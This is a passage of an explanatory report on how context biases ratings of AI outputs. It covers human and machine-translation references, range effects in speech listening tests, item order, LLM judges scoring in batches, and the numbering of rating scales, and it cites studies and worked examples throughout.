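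The human story had no score attached, but it shifted the ratings of the machine's story by up to three quarters of a point. Whether that counts as bias depends on what the ratings should have been. If the teachers' ratings are taken as one possible standard, the gap between the ratings of human and machine stories became more accurate. For relevance, it grew from 0.19 to 0.79, closer to the teachers' gap of 1.28.

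Two other results count against simple contrast. GPT-2's grammar ratings stayed level with the human writers', although contrast should have lowered them, and the teachers also rated the two as level on grammar. Ratings of the human stories stayed the same or fell slightly, although contrast with weaker stories should have raised them.

Showing workers the human story improved the comparison between the two kinds of text but made one of the absolute scores less accurate. Workers who saw only GPT-2 stories gave them 3.82 for coherence, close to the teachers' 3.73, and the score fell to 3.39 when workers also saw the human story. The teachers are an imperfect standard, though, since their agreement about how likable the stories were was no better than chance.

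Agreement among the workers also stayed close to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure on which 0 means chance, was 0.10 for the relevance of GPT-2 stories rated alone and 0.06 for the same stories rated beside human ones. The averages improved while individual ratings remained as noisy as before, so agreement alone would not have shown the improvement.

People who already have a standard may not need the human story. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a similar experiment with GPT-2 stories. Three teachers rated 200 machine stories and then 200 human ones, and three other teachers rated a random mixture. GPT-2's mean rating for cohesiveness was 3.19 in the separate set and 3.49 in the mixture. For relevance it was 2.38 and 2.37. Mixing in better stories did not lower the ratings, although the two groups of teachers may have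 differed in leniency. Karpinska and colleagues' teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most of the workers rated only one or two. The human story probably substituted for the experience those workers lacked.

Workers rated the human story as well as GPT-2's, instead of using the human story as the standard, so GPT-2 could in principle have scored higher. A rater who must score a translation by how well it matches the reference cannot report that the translation is better than the reference.

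### When the reference is no longer the best translation

This limitation became a practical problem as translation systems improved. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes an evaluation that deliberately avoided references. Bilingual annotators saw the source and one translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the source. A year later, the field's main annual competition, at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), still used both source-based and reference-based ratings. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that annotators for English to German rated against the source, so they could also rate the human translation, while for German to English the human translation was the reference and could not be rated.

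Raters who see the source don't give human references full marks. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) collected such ratings for four sets of English-German references, two of translations and two of paraphrases of those translations. The averages ranged from 80.8 to 86.7 out of 100. Picking the highest-rated version of each sentence raised the average to 95.3. Part of that gain is luck, since choosing the highest of several noisy ratings favours overrated sentences. Still, a system that beats one reference is not necessarily better than the best human translations.

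WMT campaigns now also use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. They do not have to decide what a 70 means, although they can still differ in what they count as an error. They also mark errors in the human reference, so its quality is measured too. Researchers have also tried having an AI system mark likely errors first, which gives annotators a new anchor.

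Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs they counted. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three. It came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Depending on the language pair, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments. These percentages depend on how strict the annotators were and include minor complaints, so they do not mean that most references mislead raters. They do weaken one of Ma and colleagues' assumptions, which was that mistakes in references would be few. (Kim and colleagues cite that earlier study as evidence of reference bias, which is the opposite of its conclusion.)

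Automatic metrics depend on the reference much more than the human raters in these experiments did. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested COMET, a widely used metric that receives the source, the reference and the translation. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. If COMET judged faithfulness to the source, the wrong source would have lowered the score more than the wrong reference did.

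Gain and colleagues want human raters and metrics to use references only as supporting evidence. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the target language requires the translator of the reference to choose one reading, a rater who sees only that reference will count the other reading as an error, while one who sees the source can accept both. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that people who saw the surrounding text but not the source reached results comparable to those of bilingual raters. The surrounding text would often show whose proposal it was, but raters without the source would not detect a fluent translation that consistently names the wrong man.

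## The quality of the other items: listening tests of synthetic speech

Workers in a study by Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-2's stories lower marks when they also rated human stories. Most people who rate AI outputs judge dozens or hundreds of items in a sitting, and the whole set can shift their ratings in the same way, even if nobody has named one item as the standard. The clearest evidence comes from listening tests of synthetic speech, in which researchers have kept the voices the same and changed the other items in the test.

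### Range and rank

The best-known account of such effects is range-frequency theory, which dates from the 1960s. Its originator, the psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes it as a weighted average:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is the rater's judgment of an item, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, its distance above the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its rank, the share of the items it beats. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and Parducci uses 0.5 in his worked example. The rater stretches J to fit the scale, so on a 1-to-5 scale the rating is 1 + 4 × J.

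The table shows the formula's results for an invented item with a quality of 70 out of 100, rated in four different sets.

| The set | R | F | Rating at w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Spread evenly from 60 to 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| From 0 to 100, with nine in ten items above 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| From 0 to 100, with nine in ten items below 70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 4.2 |

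In the first two rows R and F are equal, so the weight makes no difference. The item loses 1.8 points because the bad items are gone. These raters spread their scores over the whole scale, however narrow the real range of quality. This is called range-equalizing bias. In the third row the set again contains some very bad items, but most of the lost points do not return because the item still ranks near the bottom.

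Parducci tested the theory by having participants turn over cards worth a few cents and rate each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group won between 1 and 21 cents per card, with larger amounts more common, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, with smaller amounts more common. Both groups averaged 14 cents per card, but the average rating was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. The formula predicted 4.5 and 3.5. Participants could read the value of every win, so they can't have misperceived it. The other amounts they won changed how good a given amount seemed, or at least which number they thought it deserved.

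Parducci reports the same pattern for lifted weights, the sizes of squares and the sweetness of lemonade. In these experiments the researcher controlled nearly everything participants had to compare. People who judge a voice have heard other voices all their lives, so the theory could easily fail for speech.

### Narrowing the test to the best voices

*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) combined speech samples from more than a decade of competitions in one large listening test. The competitions covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another. Most of the 187 "systems" were machines, but some were recordings of people. Within each competition, the new scores correlated strongly with the original results.

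Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, ran four more tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of those systems (roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%). They recruited 200 native English speakers, each of whom took part in only one test. Every listener rated about 180 samples from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Listeners heard more samples per system in the tests with fewer systems.

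The last three columns compare each new test with the original. The falls are in MOS points, and the last two columns cover only the top 11 systems, which appeared in every test.

| Test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall | Significant differences, top 11 | Rank correlation with original, top 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (187 systems) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
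| Top 50% | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Top 25% | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| Top 12% | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Top 6% | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

Listeners gave no 1s to the top 11 systems in the original test, but gave many when they heard only those 11. Scores usually fell most for the systems that ranked low in a test. The largest fall was 1.28 points, for a 2011 competition entry that came last among the 11. The best systems' scores barely changed, and the largest rise was 0.15, for a professional audiobook reader. Range-frequency theory predicts this pattern, because the best item stays at the top of the range in every set while the bottom item changes from set to set.

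Part of the 1.28 could be due to chance. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the 11 by their original scores, which favours overrated systems, and they suspect that this one's original rank was unreliable. But an average of 304 ratings on a five-point scale is usually accurate to within about a tenth of a point, so such chance error explains little. The new tests used different listeners, which could explain more. Comparisons among the four new tests avoid this problem because the researchers recruited listeners for all four in the same way.

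Eleven systems make 55 pairs. Listeners reliably distinguished 2 of these pairs in the original test and 25 in each of the two narrowest tests. More ratings can't fully explain the difference, because the top-50% test separated 11 pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. A statistical correction could explain part of it. Comparing many pairs requires stronger evidence for each one, and the original test's 187 systems make 17,391 pairs. Cooper and Yamagishi applied such a correction but do not give the number of pairs they used in it. If they used all the pairs in each test, a difference in the original test had to be much clearer to count as reliable.

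The 384 ratings per system in the narrowest test came from 24 people. The statistical test treated each rating as independent, but one listener's dislike of a voice could affect 16 ratings. This is probably not a serious problem, because the top-12% test had twice as many listeners and produced the same count.

The falling correlations in the last column are harder to interpret. The original test hardly separated the top 11 systems, so its order for them was partly chance, though the two pairs it did separate kept their order in the new tests. That chance can't explain why the match got worse as the tests narrowed, because all four comparisons use the same original scores. The top-6% test had three times as many ratings per system as the top-50% test, so it should have matched the original better if both measured the same thing. Perhaps listeners who hear only good voices notice finer points,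 such as intonation, which matter less when many voices buzz or crackle. Eleven systems are too few to be sure, since a correlation of 0.31 across 11 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

### What listeners kept

Ratings in the top-6% test were strongly skewed, with most at the high end, even though these listeners had never heard the poor systems. If listeners had simply spread their ratings over the scale, low scores would have been about as common as high ones. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners kept some sense of absolute quality while they adjusted their scores to fill the scale.

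This is good evidence that rank alone didn't determine the ratings, because ratings based only on rank would be spread evenly across the scale. It is weaker evidence about range, because stretching a set of scores keeps the shape of their distribution. If most samples were excellent and a few were flawed, the stretched ratings would still cluster at the top. Such a mixture is likely, since five of the 11 "systems" were natural speech. It is still plausible that listeners used an absolute standard, since they know what people sound like and the scale was labeled with words. Range-frequency theory can accommodate this if listeners also compare the samples with voices they remember from outside the test.

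### Better rivals and published scores

Adding better systems to a test also lowers the scores of the others. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best representative of each older type of speech synthesis from a 2013 competition and tested them alongside four modern systems. Cooper and Yamagishi report that the three older systems each lost a full point. They kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

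The formula also predicts this. Two systems with qualities of 30 and 40 get scores of 3.4 and 4.2 in a set spread evenly from 0 to 50, but 2.2 and 2.6 in a set spread evenly from 0 to 100. The gap between them halves, so the same number of listeners may no longer detect it. ADAPT's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023) summarizes a later article by the same three researchers, who ran four experiments of this kind. They concluded that MOS behaves more like a relative score, although people use it as an absolute one.

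Cooper and Yamagishi end with the published scores of Tacotron 2, a neural text-to-speech system. Its developers reported an MOS of 4.53 in 2018, and other researchers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Its rivals improved over those years, so range-equalizing bias would produce a decline like this. But Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing the three figures directly is invalid, because the tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, software for generating the sound, and even the steps on the rating scale. The 2022 version may really have sounded worse.

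In the invented example, a developer could raise a system's score from 2.0 to 3.8 without improving it, by adding weaker systems to the test. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers of scientific papers not to accept comparisons between MOS values from separate tests. Anyone who claims to beat a rival system should include it in the same test. This makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't show whether a system is good enough.

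### Fixed good and bad samples

If the ends of the range determine the ratings, one solution is to put the same very good and very bad samples in every test. Audio engineers do this in MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", a standard method for testing audio compression. Listeners can play an original recording and rate several versions of it from 0 to 100. The versions include an unmarked copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and samples deliberately degraded by filtering out the higher frequencies. The standard calls these degraded samples "anchors", although they are sounds, not numbers.

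These fixed samples hold R constant for everything between them but do not control F, so listeners' ratings can still depend on whether most of the other samples are good or bad. Zieliński (2015) tested this in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* with 120 people who had never taken part in a listening test. He made many versions of one jazz-rock excerpt by cutting off the sound above different frequencies, with lower cut-offs sounding more muffled. Each listener rated 11 versions. Six were the same for everyone, including the original and the two filtered samples that the standard requires, with cut-offs at 3.5 and 7 kHz. The other five were mostly clear for half the listeners and mostly muffled for the other half.

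Listeners in both conditions put the original near the top of the scale and the 3.5 kHz sample near the bottom. The 7 kHz sample scored 27.3 points higher among the muffled versions than among the clear ones. It beats 2 of the 10 other versions in the clear set and 7 of the 10 in the muffled set, so F differs by 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the formula predicts a similar difference of 25 points out of 100.

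Zieliński mainly wanted to know whether the screen caused the effect. MUSHRA shows a row of sliders, one for each sample, and listeners might space the sliders evenly because it looks neat. He gave half the listeners a single slider that showed one sample at a time, and the shift did not shrink. He also compared his result with two earlier studies of experienced listeners, whose largest shifts were 22 and 17 points. Training may therefore reduce the shift, but the studies also differed in other ways. One of the earlier studies, from 2007, also varied the range of quality and found shifts of up to 13 points.

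*Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), by Balyka and Zieliński, confirms that the other samples have a strong influence. It reports tests with more than 120 untrained listeners, some of whom used a scale without the usual quality words. The mix of good and bad samples distorted the scale more than the words did.

Fixed samples affect ratings, so differences in their quality between tests create another difficulty. Schinkel-Bielefeld found that listeners shifted their scales by up to 60% of the difference. A change of only 5 points in a fixed sample was enough to make scores from different tests hard to compare.

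Listeners also tend to avoid the extremes of the scale, according to *ODAQ* (2024), a public collection of audio ratings from a MUSHRA test. The lowest average score for any item was 10.6. This tendency, called contraction bias, partly offsets range-equalizing bias, and the balance between the two may differ from test to test.

Cooper and colleagues point out that no true MUSHRA test of text-to-speech exists, because the field has no agreed low-quality samples. Zieliński adds that fixed samples work only if their flaws sound similar to those of the items under test. A muffled recording of a person, for example, is a poor match for a clear voice that stresses the wrong word. Chatbot developers face a similar problem, since there is no agreed example of an answer that is bad in every way an answer can be.

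### Linking tests through shared items

Another remedy is to let scores shift and try to measure by how much. The evaluator includes some of the same items in both tests and uses their scores to convert one test's scale to the other's.

The invented sets from the start of this section show how this works. An item of quality 60 gets 3.4 in the wide test and 1 in the narrow one, and an item of quality 100 gets 5 in both. A straight line through these two points gives the conversion:

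score in the wide test = 3 + 0.4 × score in the narrow test

The item of quality 70, which scored 2.0 in the narrow test, converts to 3.8, its score in the wide test.

One shared item isn't enough. If the evaluator had used only the item of quality 100, which scored 5 in both tests, no conversion would have seemed necessary. Natural speech, the easiest shared item to include in speech tests, has the same weakness. Shared items at both ends of the scale aren't always enough either. In Zieliński's experiment the best and worst samples scored about the same in both sets, so a line through them would leave the 27-point difference in the middle uncorrected. The evaluator would need shared items at several levels of quality, and would probably have to fit a curve instead of a line.

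The same arithmetic can correct individual raters. Akrami and Gamper (2022), in *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, fitted a straight line for each rater to map that rater's scores onto other people's average scores for the same samples. In a trial with 29,294 samples and 3,363 raters, the correction brought most raters closer to averages from people whose scores weren't used in the fit. It corrects for leniency and for using only part of the scale, but it can't remove a shift that affects everyone in a test, because the average shifts too. Akrami and Gamper mention that Recommendation P.1401 from the International Telecommunication Union has methods for reconciling MOS values from separate experiments.

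Using bad samples as shared items to link tests widens the range of quality, and listeners then compress the differences among the good samples. In the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, a competition for text-to-speech systems, the organisers included two baseline systems that scored very low. According to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), a report by one of the entrants, this "somewhat compresses the scale for the best models". The organisers ran a second test with only the best three or four systems, using the MUSHRA method. A wide test shows roughly how good each system is compared with the baselines, and a narrow one can then show which of the best systems is better.

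### Comparing two samples at a time

Listeners can also hear two samples and choose the better one. This leaves them no rating scale to spread their answers across, and Cooper and Yamagishi call such tests an extreme case of narrowing the range. Cooper and colleagues note that paired comparisons can reveal finer differences than MOS tests, which is useful now that the best voices all score near the top of the scale.

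Comparing every pair of systems takes 55 comparisons for 11 systems and 17,391 for 187. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by asking listeners to pick the best and the worst of a small group. With four samples, these two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, tested both paired comparison and best-worst scaling against MOS. They write that forced choices could, in principle, make results depend less on the material in the test.

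The other samples in a test may still have some effect on choices between voices. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports experiments in which people sorted colours. Changing the proportion of blue ones shifted the boundary people drew between colours, by an amount that range-frequency theory can predict. In a second task, people judged only how similar the colours were, and those judgments also depended on the mix. If voices work the same way, the other samples can change how two voices sound compared with each other, as well as the numbers people give them. This would affect a choice between the two voices, though probably less than it affects a rating.

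Paired comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. If every system improved by the same amount, listeners would make the same choices, so the choices alone can't set an acceptance threshold. An evaluator who needs a threshold can compare every system with one fixed sample and accept those that listeners prefer at least half the time. That sample then defines "good enough", so it has to stay the same in every later test.

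Another option is to have each person rate a single item, with no others to compare it with. Zieliński mentions evidence that such tests reduce some of these effects in speech ratings. But they need many more people and may be less sensitive to differences. Each person also has to judge the item by a standard from outside the test, and these standards will differ.

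## The item rated just before

The order of items can change their scores, even when every rater scores the same set. In a sequence effect, a rating depends on the item, or the rating, that came just before it. Researchers have found that ratings can shift toward the earlier item (assimilation) or away from it (contrast).

### Measuring a sequence effect

The usual tool is a regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one factor while others stay the same. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, use this one:

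Y(t) = b0 + b1 × Y(t − 1) + b2 × G(t) + e

Y(t) is a rater's score for the item in position t, and Y(t − 1) is the same rater's score for the item before it. G(t) is a separate estimate of the item's quality, such as an expert's score, and e is noise. If raters respond only to the current item, b1 is zero. A positive b1 indicates assimilation and a negative b1 indicates contrast.

Suppose a rater shifts each score by a tenth of the previous score's distance from 50, up if the previous score was above 50 and down if it was below.

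| Position | Quality | Previous score | Score given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | – | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 54 |
| 3 | 10 | 54 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4 | 46 |

The items in positions 2 and 4 are equally good, but their scores differ by 8 points. The scores just before them differ by about 80, so b1 is about 8/80, or 0.1.

Differences in leniency between raters can produce a positive b1 even when there is no sequence effect. Suppose two raters score a series of items that all have a quality of 50, and one gives every item 60 while the other gives every item 40. Each rater's score then always matches their previous one, and a regression on both raters' scores gives a b1 of 1. Researchers avoid this by including each rater's average in the regression, or by standardizing the scores, which means subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Neither step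 corrects for a rater who is generous for ten minutes and strict for the next ten, because neighbouring scores will still resemble each other.

The items also need to be in random order. If an evaluator sorts them from best to worst, good items follow good items, so the previous score is correlated with the current item's quality. G would correct for this only if it measured quality perfectly. Sorting can also bias the raters directly. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) studied random ordering as a way to stop assessors of search results from overrating documents that search engines had ranked highly.

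If each rater sees the items in a different random order, the same item follows good items for some raters and bad ones for others, so a researcher can compare its ratings in the two cases. A single random order shared by all raters doesn't allow this comparison, because each item always comes after the same one.

### Crowdsourced labels and translations

Mathur and colleagues applied the regression to existing data from four crowdsourced tasks. Workers given the same batch of items generally saw them in the same order.

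In two of the tasks, workers chose between two answers, judging either whether one sentence follows from another or which of two events happened first. After excluding workers who gave the same answer to every question in a batch, b1 was −0.19 in the first task and −0.51 in the second. These figures describe changes in odds, so a worker who says "yes" half the time after a "no" would say it about 45% of the time after a "yes" in the first task and about 38% in the second. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end.

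In the third task, workers rated news headlines for several emotions from 0 to 100. Among workers whose ratings followed the experts', the rating of one headline had no clear effect on the rating of the next. This may be because they rated six other emotions between one rating of, say, anger and the next.

The fourth task is the closest to rating AI outputs. Workers scored machine translations from 0 to 100 by how much of a reference's meaning each translation conveyed, in batches of 100, with at least 15 workers per batch. After the researchers standardized each worker's scores, b1 was 0.030 for the most reliable workers and 0.192 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. Among the reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than one point if a worker's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points.

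A more direct comparison found a larger effect. Translations rated just after a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those rated just after a low-scoring one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues think a gap of 0.18 is likely large enough to change the ranking of systems.

With a b1 of 0.030, the gap should have been only about 0.07. The regression probably underestimates the effect, because it estimated quality as the average score from workers who had all seen the same order, so any shift they shared counted as quality. The direct comparison may overestimate the effect, because it doesn't adjust for quality. Each group contained only about 400 positions in the batches, and good translations may by chance have followed good ones slightly more often. That could account for part of the 0.12, though probably not all.

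The researchers don't expect this bias to distort the systems' average scores much in these data, because the systems appeared in random order. The scores of individual translations remain biased, which matters to anyone who uses them to train an automatic metric. An evaluator could also raise a system's score on purpose by always placing its translations after good ones.

The effect faded within a batch. For the reliable workers, b1 fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still settling on a scale at the start. Over longer periods, fatigue may strengthen the effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and the increase was steady for two of the three. Runs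 also lengthen when one label becomes more common in the material, so fatigue may not be the only cause.

### A run of good or poor search results

Assessors for search engine tests judge how relevant each document is to a query. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) varied the documents that assessors saw first. Those who began with documents of low relevance gave later documents higher scores than those who began with moderately or highly relevant ones. This contrast effect is called threshold priming because the early documents seem to set the standard for judging the rest.

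Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, varied only the one document rated before the target and mostly found assimilation, a shift toward the earlier label. They took 400 queries from Bing and chose three documents for each, two as anchors and one as the target. One group of professional assessors labeled the target alone as Bad, Good or Perfect. Two other groups each labeled one of the anchors first. Assessors who had labeled the anchor Good or Perfect were most likely to give the target the same label. Those who had labeled the anchor Bad were less likely to label the target Bad than assessors who saw the target alone.

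Shokouhi and colleagues argue that the two studies don't conflict, because many documents at the start change an assessor's general expectations, while a single document mainly leads the assessor to expect a similar one next. That is plausible, but leniency could also explain part of their result. They grouped the targets by the label the assessors had given the anchor, and an assessor who gives "Perfect" easily is likely to give it twice in a row. Scholer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which documents came first.

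Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found that assessors were more likely to call the same documents relevant when they appeared among randomly chosen documents than among documents selected for likely relevance (0.54 against 0.42). This supports the contrast effect for longer sequences, though the difference may come from the whole set, as in the listening tests, as much as from the order.

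### Three reviews to warm up

If the first few items cause the most error, an evaluator can choose them carefully and discard their scores. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, tested this in 17 experiments with 1,640 online workers, who scored customer reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). Workers who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with very negative reviews gave higher ones. Error was the average distance between a worker's score and a benchmark, the average score from a large group that saw the reviews in random order. When the 15 reviews had no warm-up, error was 19% higher on the first five than on the last five.

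As a remedy, Toker and colleagues added three reviews at the beginning. They call these calibration reviews, but the reviews came without scores, so they are not what this report calls calibration examples. To choose them, the researchers trained a model to predict from the first three reviews whether a worker's later error would be high or low. It was right 61% of the time, modestly better than guessing. Under the rules they drew from the model, the first review should not be extreme in either direction, the second should be very negative, and the third should deserve about a 3. Raters should also largely agree on the second and third.

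| Reviews | No warm-up | Three random reviews | Three chosen reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food, first set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | – | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | – | 0.16 |

On the first set of food reviews, random warm-up reviews produced about a third of the improvement. The rules came from food reviews but also worked for hotels, which suggests they are not specific to one kind of product.

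The reported reductions of 19% to 24% overstate how much total error fell. Workers had to give whole numbers, but the benchmark could be a decimal such as 3.4, so even a perfect worker would miss it by 0.19 to 0.25 on average. The table must show only the error above that minimum, since its hotel figures are smaller than the minimum itself. With the minimum added back, the reductions are roughly 11% to 14%.

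The researchers also recruited more workers when a comparison had not yet reached statistical significance, which makes false positives more likely. The differences were highly significant in all three sets, so the improvement is probably real. But it may not come from a weaker sequence effect, because the error measure also includes leniency and noise, and the practice workers got from three extra reviews could reduce those.

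### LLM judges that score a batch

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so when an LLM judge receives one item per call, no previous item can influence its rating. But engineers often put several items into one prompt to save money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, adapted Scholer and colleagues' experiment to such batches.

The researchers used ten search queries, with passages that human assessors had already scored from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer). Each batch had four or eight passages that deserved either a 3 or a 0, followed by four or eight that deserved a 2. The model scored each batch in one response, and the researchers ran 20 trials per query. The table gives the average score for the passages that deserved a 2 across the ten queries.

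| Model | 4 + 4 passages, after 3s | 4 + 4 passages, after 0s | 8 + 8 passages, after 3s | 8 + 8 passages, after 0s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

In the shorter batches, all four models gave lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. With an acceptance threshold of 1.5, GPT-4's average would pass or fail depending only on the earlier passages. In the longer batches, the gap widened for GPT-4, shrank for the smaller Llama model and slightly reversed for the larger one. GPT-4 came closest to the correct score of 2 after eight irrelevant passages. The experiment didn't have the models score passages alone, so it's unclear whether the relevant passages lowered the scores or the irrelevant ones raised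 them.

It also doesn't show that the order matters. An LLM judge processes the whole prompt before producing the first score, so the effect may come from the mix of passages in the batch. Moving the passages that deserve a 2 to the front would test this. The effect could also come from the scores the model has already written, which remain in its input as it writes the next ones.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told the judges to imitate people with particular personality traits. For each personality, they counted how many of eight batch designs showed a smaller gap than with no personality. High agreeableness narrowed the gap in all eight for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism narrowed it in six of eight for each model. The researchers did not check accuracy,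 which matters because a judge that gave every passage the same score would have no gap. These models are several generations old in 2026, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current judges, and developers who score items in batches would have to measure it with their own model.

### Several qualities in one response

An LLM judge that scores a single output can still have earlier scores in its context. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one response. Each piece of text a language model generates depends on what it has already written, so the coherence score could influence the consistency score.

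GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores, so each GPT-4 score added little information beyond the other. Some correlation is reasonable because good summaries tend to be good in several ways. Novikova and colleagues also found that crowdworkers give more similar scores when they rate several criteria together. But the GPT-4 study doesn't report the correlation when GPT-4 scores each quality in a separate call, so part of the 0.979 could come from a general impression of the summary that would affect separate scores too.

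A second experiment, with GPT-3.5, moved coherence to different positions among the four qualities. The model's agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.400 when coherence came first, then 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 in later positions. Kendall's tau compares how two sets of scores order pairs of items. Ignoring ties, 0.400 means that the model and the experts agreed on 70% of pairs, and 0.368 means about 68%. This drop is much smaller than one might expect from the correlation of 0.979.

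Stureborg and colleagues recommend scoring one quality per response. They tested their full set of recommendations on a benchmark with only one quality to score, so the test doesn't show how much this advice helps.

### What each remedy removes

Giving each rater a different random order turns a shared error into noise, which averaging reduces. In the invented example, 15 raters who all scored the item of quality 50 right after a 90 would each give it 54, so their average would also be 54. If the previous scores instead varied between raters with a standard deviation of 25, each rater's shift would typically be about 2.5 points in either direction, and the average of 15 raters would typically be off by only 0.65.

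Giving each rater a separate random order lowers their agreement, although the averages become more accurate. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), every annotator had a separate random order. One annotator noticed that they scored texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones, and the article suggests that the different orders explain some of the disagreement. A fixed order would have shifted everyone's ratings in a similar way and probably raised the ICC. Random order also can't remove an effect of the set as a whole, since every rater still sees the same mix.

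Standardizing each rater's scores removes differences in leniency and in how much of the scale raters use, but not the effect of order. In the invented example, the two equally good items still have different standardized scores, 0.14 and −0.14. Mathur and colleagues found their sequence effect in translation scores that had already been standardized. Standardizing also discards the absolute level, so the results can't be compared with a fixed acceptance threshold. If one rater received better items than another, standardizing removes that real difference too.

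Rating each item in a separate call keeps earlier items and scores out of an LLM judge's input. Human raters would get the same protection only if each person rated a single item. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the batches and having the model judge the same documents in several random orders, but this can require more processing than separate calls. A judge that scores a batch of eight documents in eight orders processes 64 documents, while eight separate calls process each document once, plus eight copies of the instructions.

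## The ends and numerals of the scale

Even when a person rates a single item, with no others before or beside it, the numerals on the scale can affect the rating. Survey respondents treat 0 to 10 and −5 to 5 as different scales, though both have eleven steps and designers often treat the numerals as neutral.

### The same ladder, numbered from 0 or from −5

In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German pollster, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Each person picked a step on a printed ladder that ran from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for some people, chosen at random, and −5 to 5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of people with the 0-to-10 ladder chose one of the bottom six steps, compared with 13% of those with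 the −5-to-5 ladder. The average answer was 6.4 on the 0-to-10 ladder and 7.3 on the −5-to-5 ladder, after adding 5 to each answer on the latter to make the two comparable.

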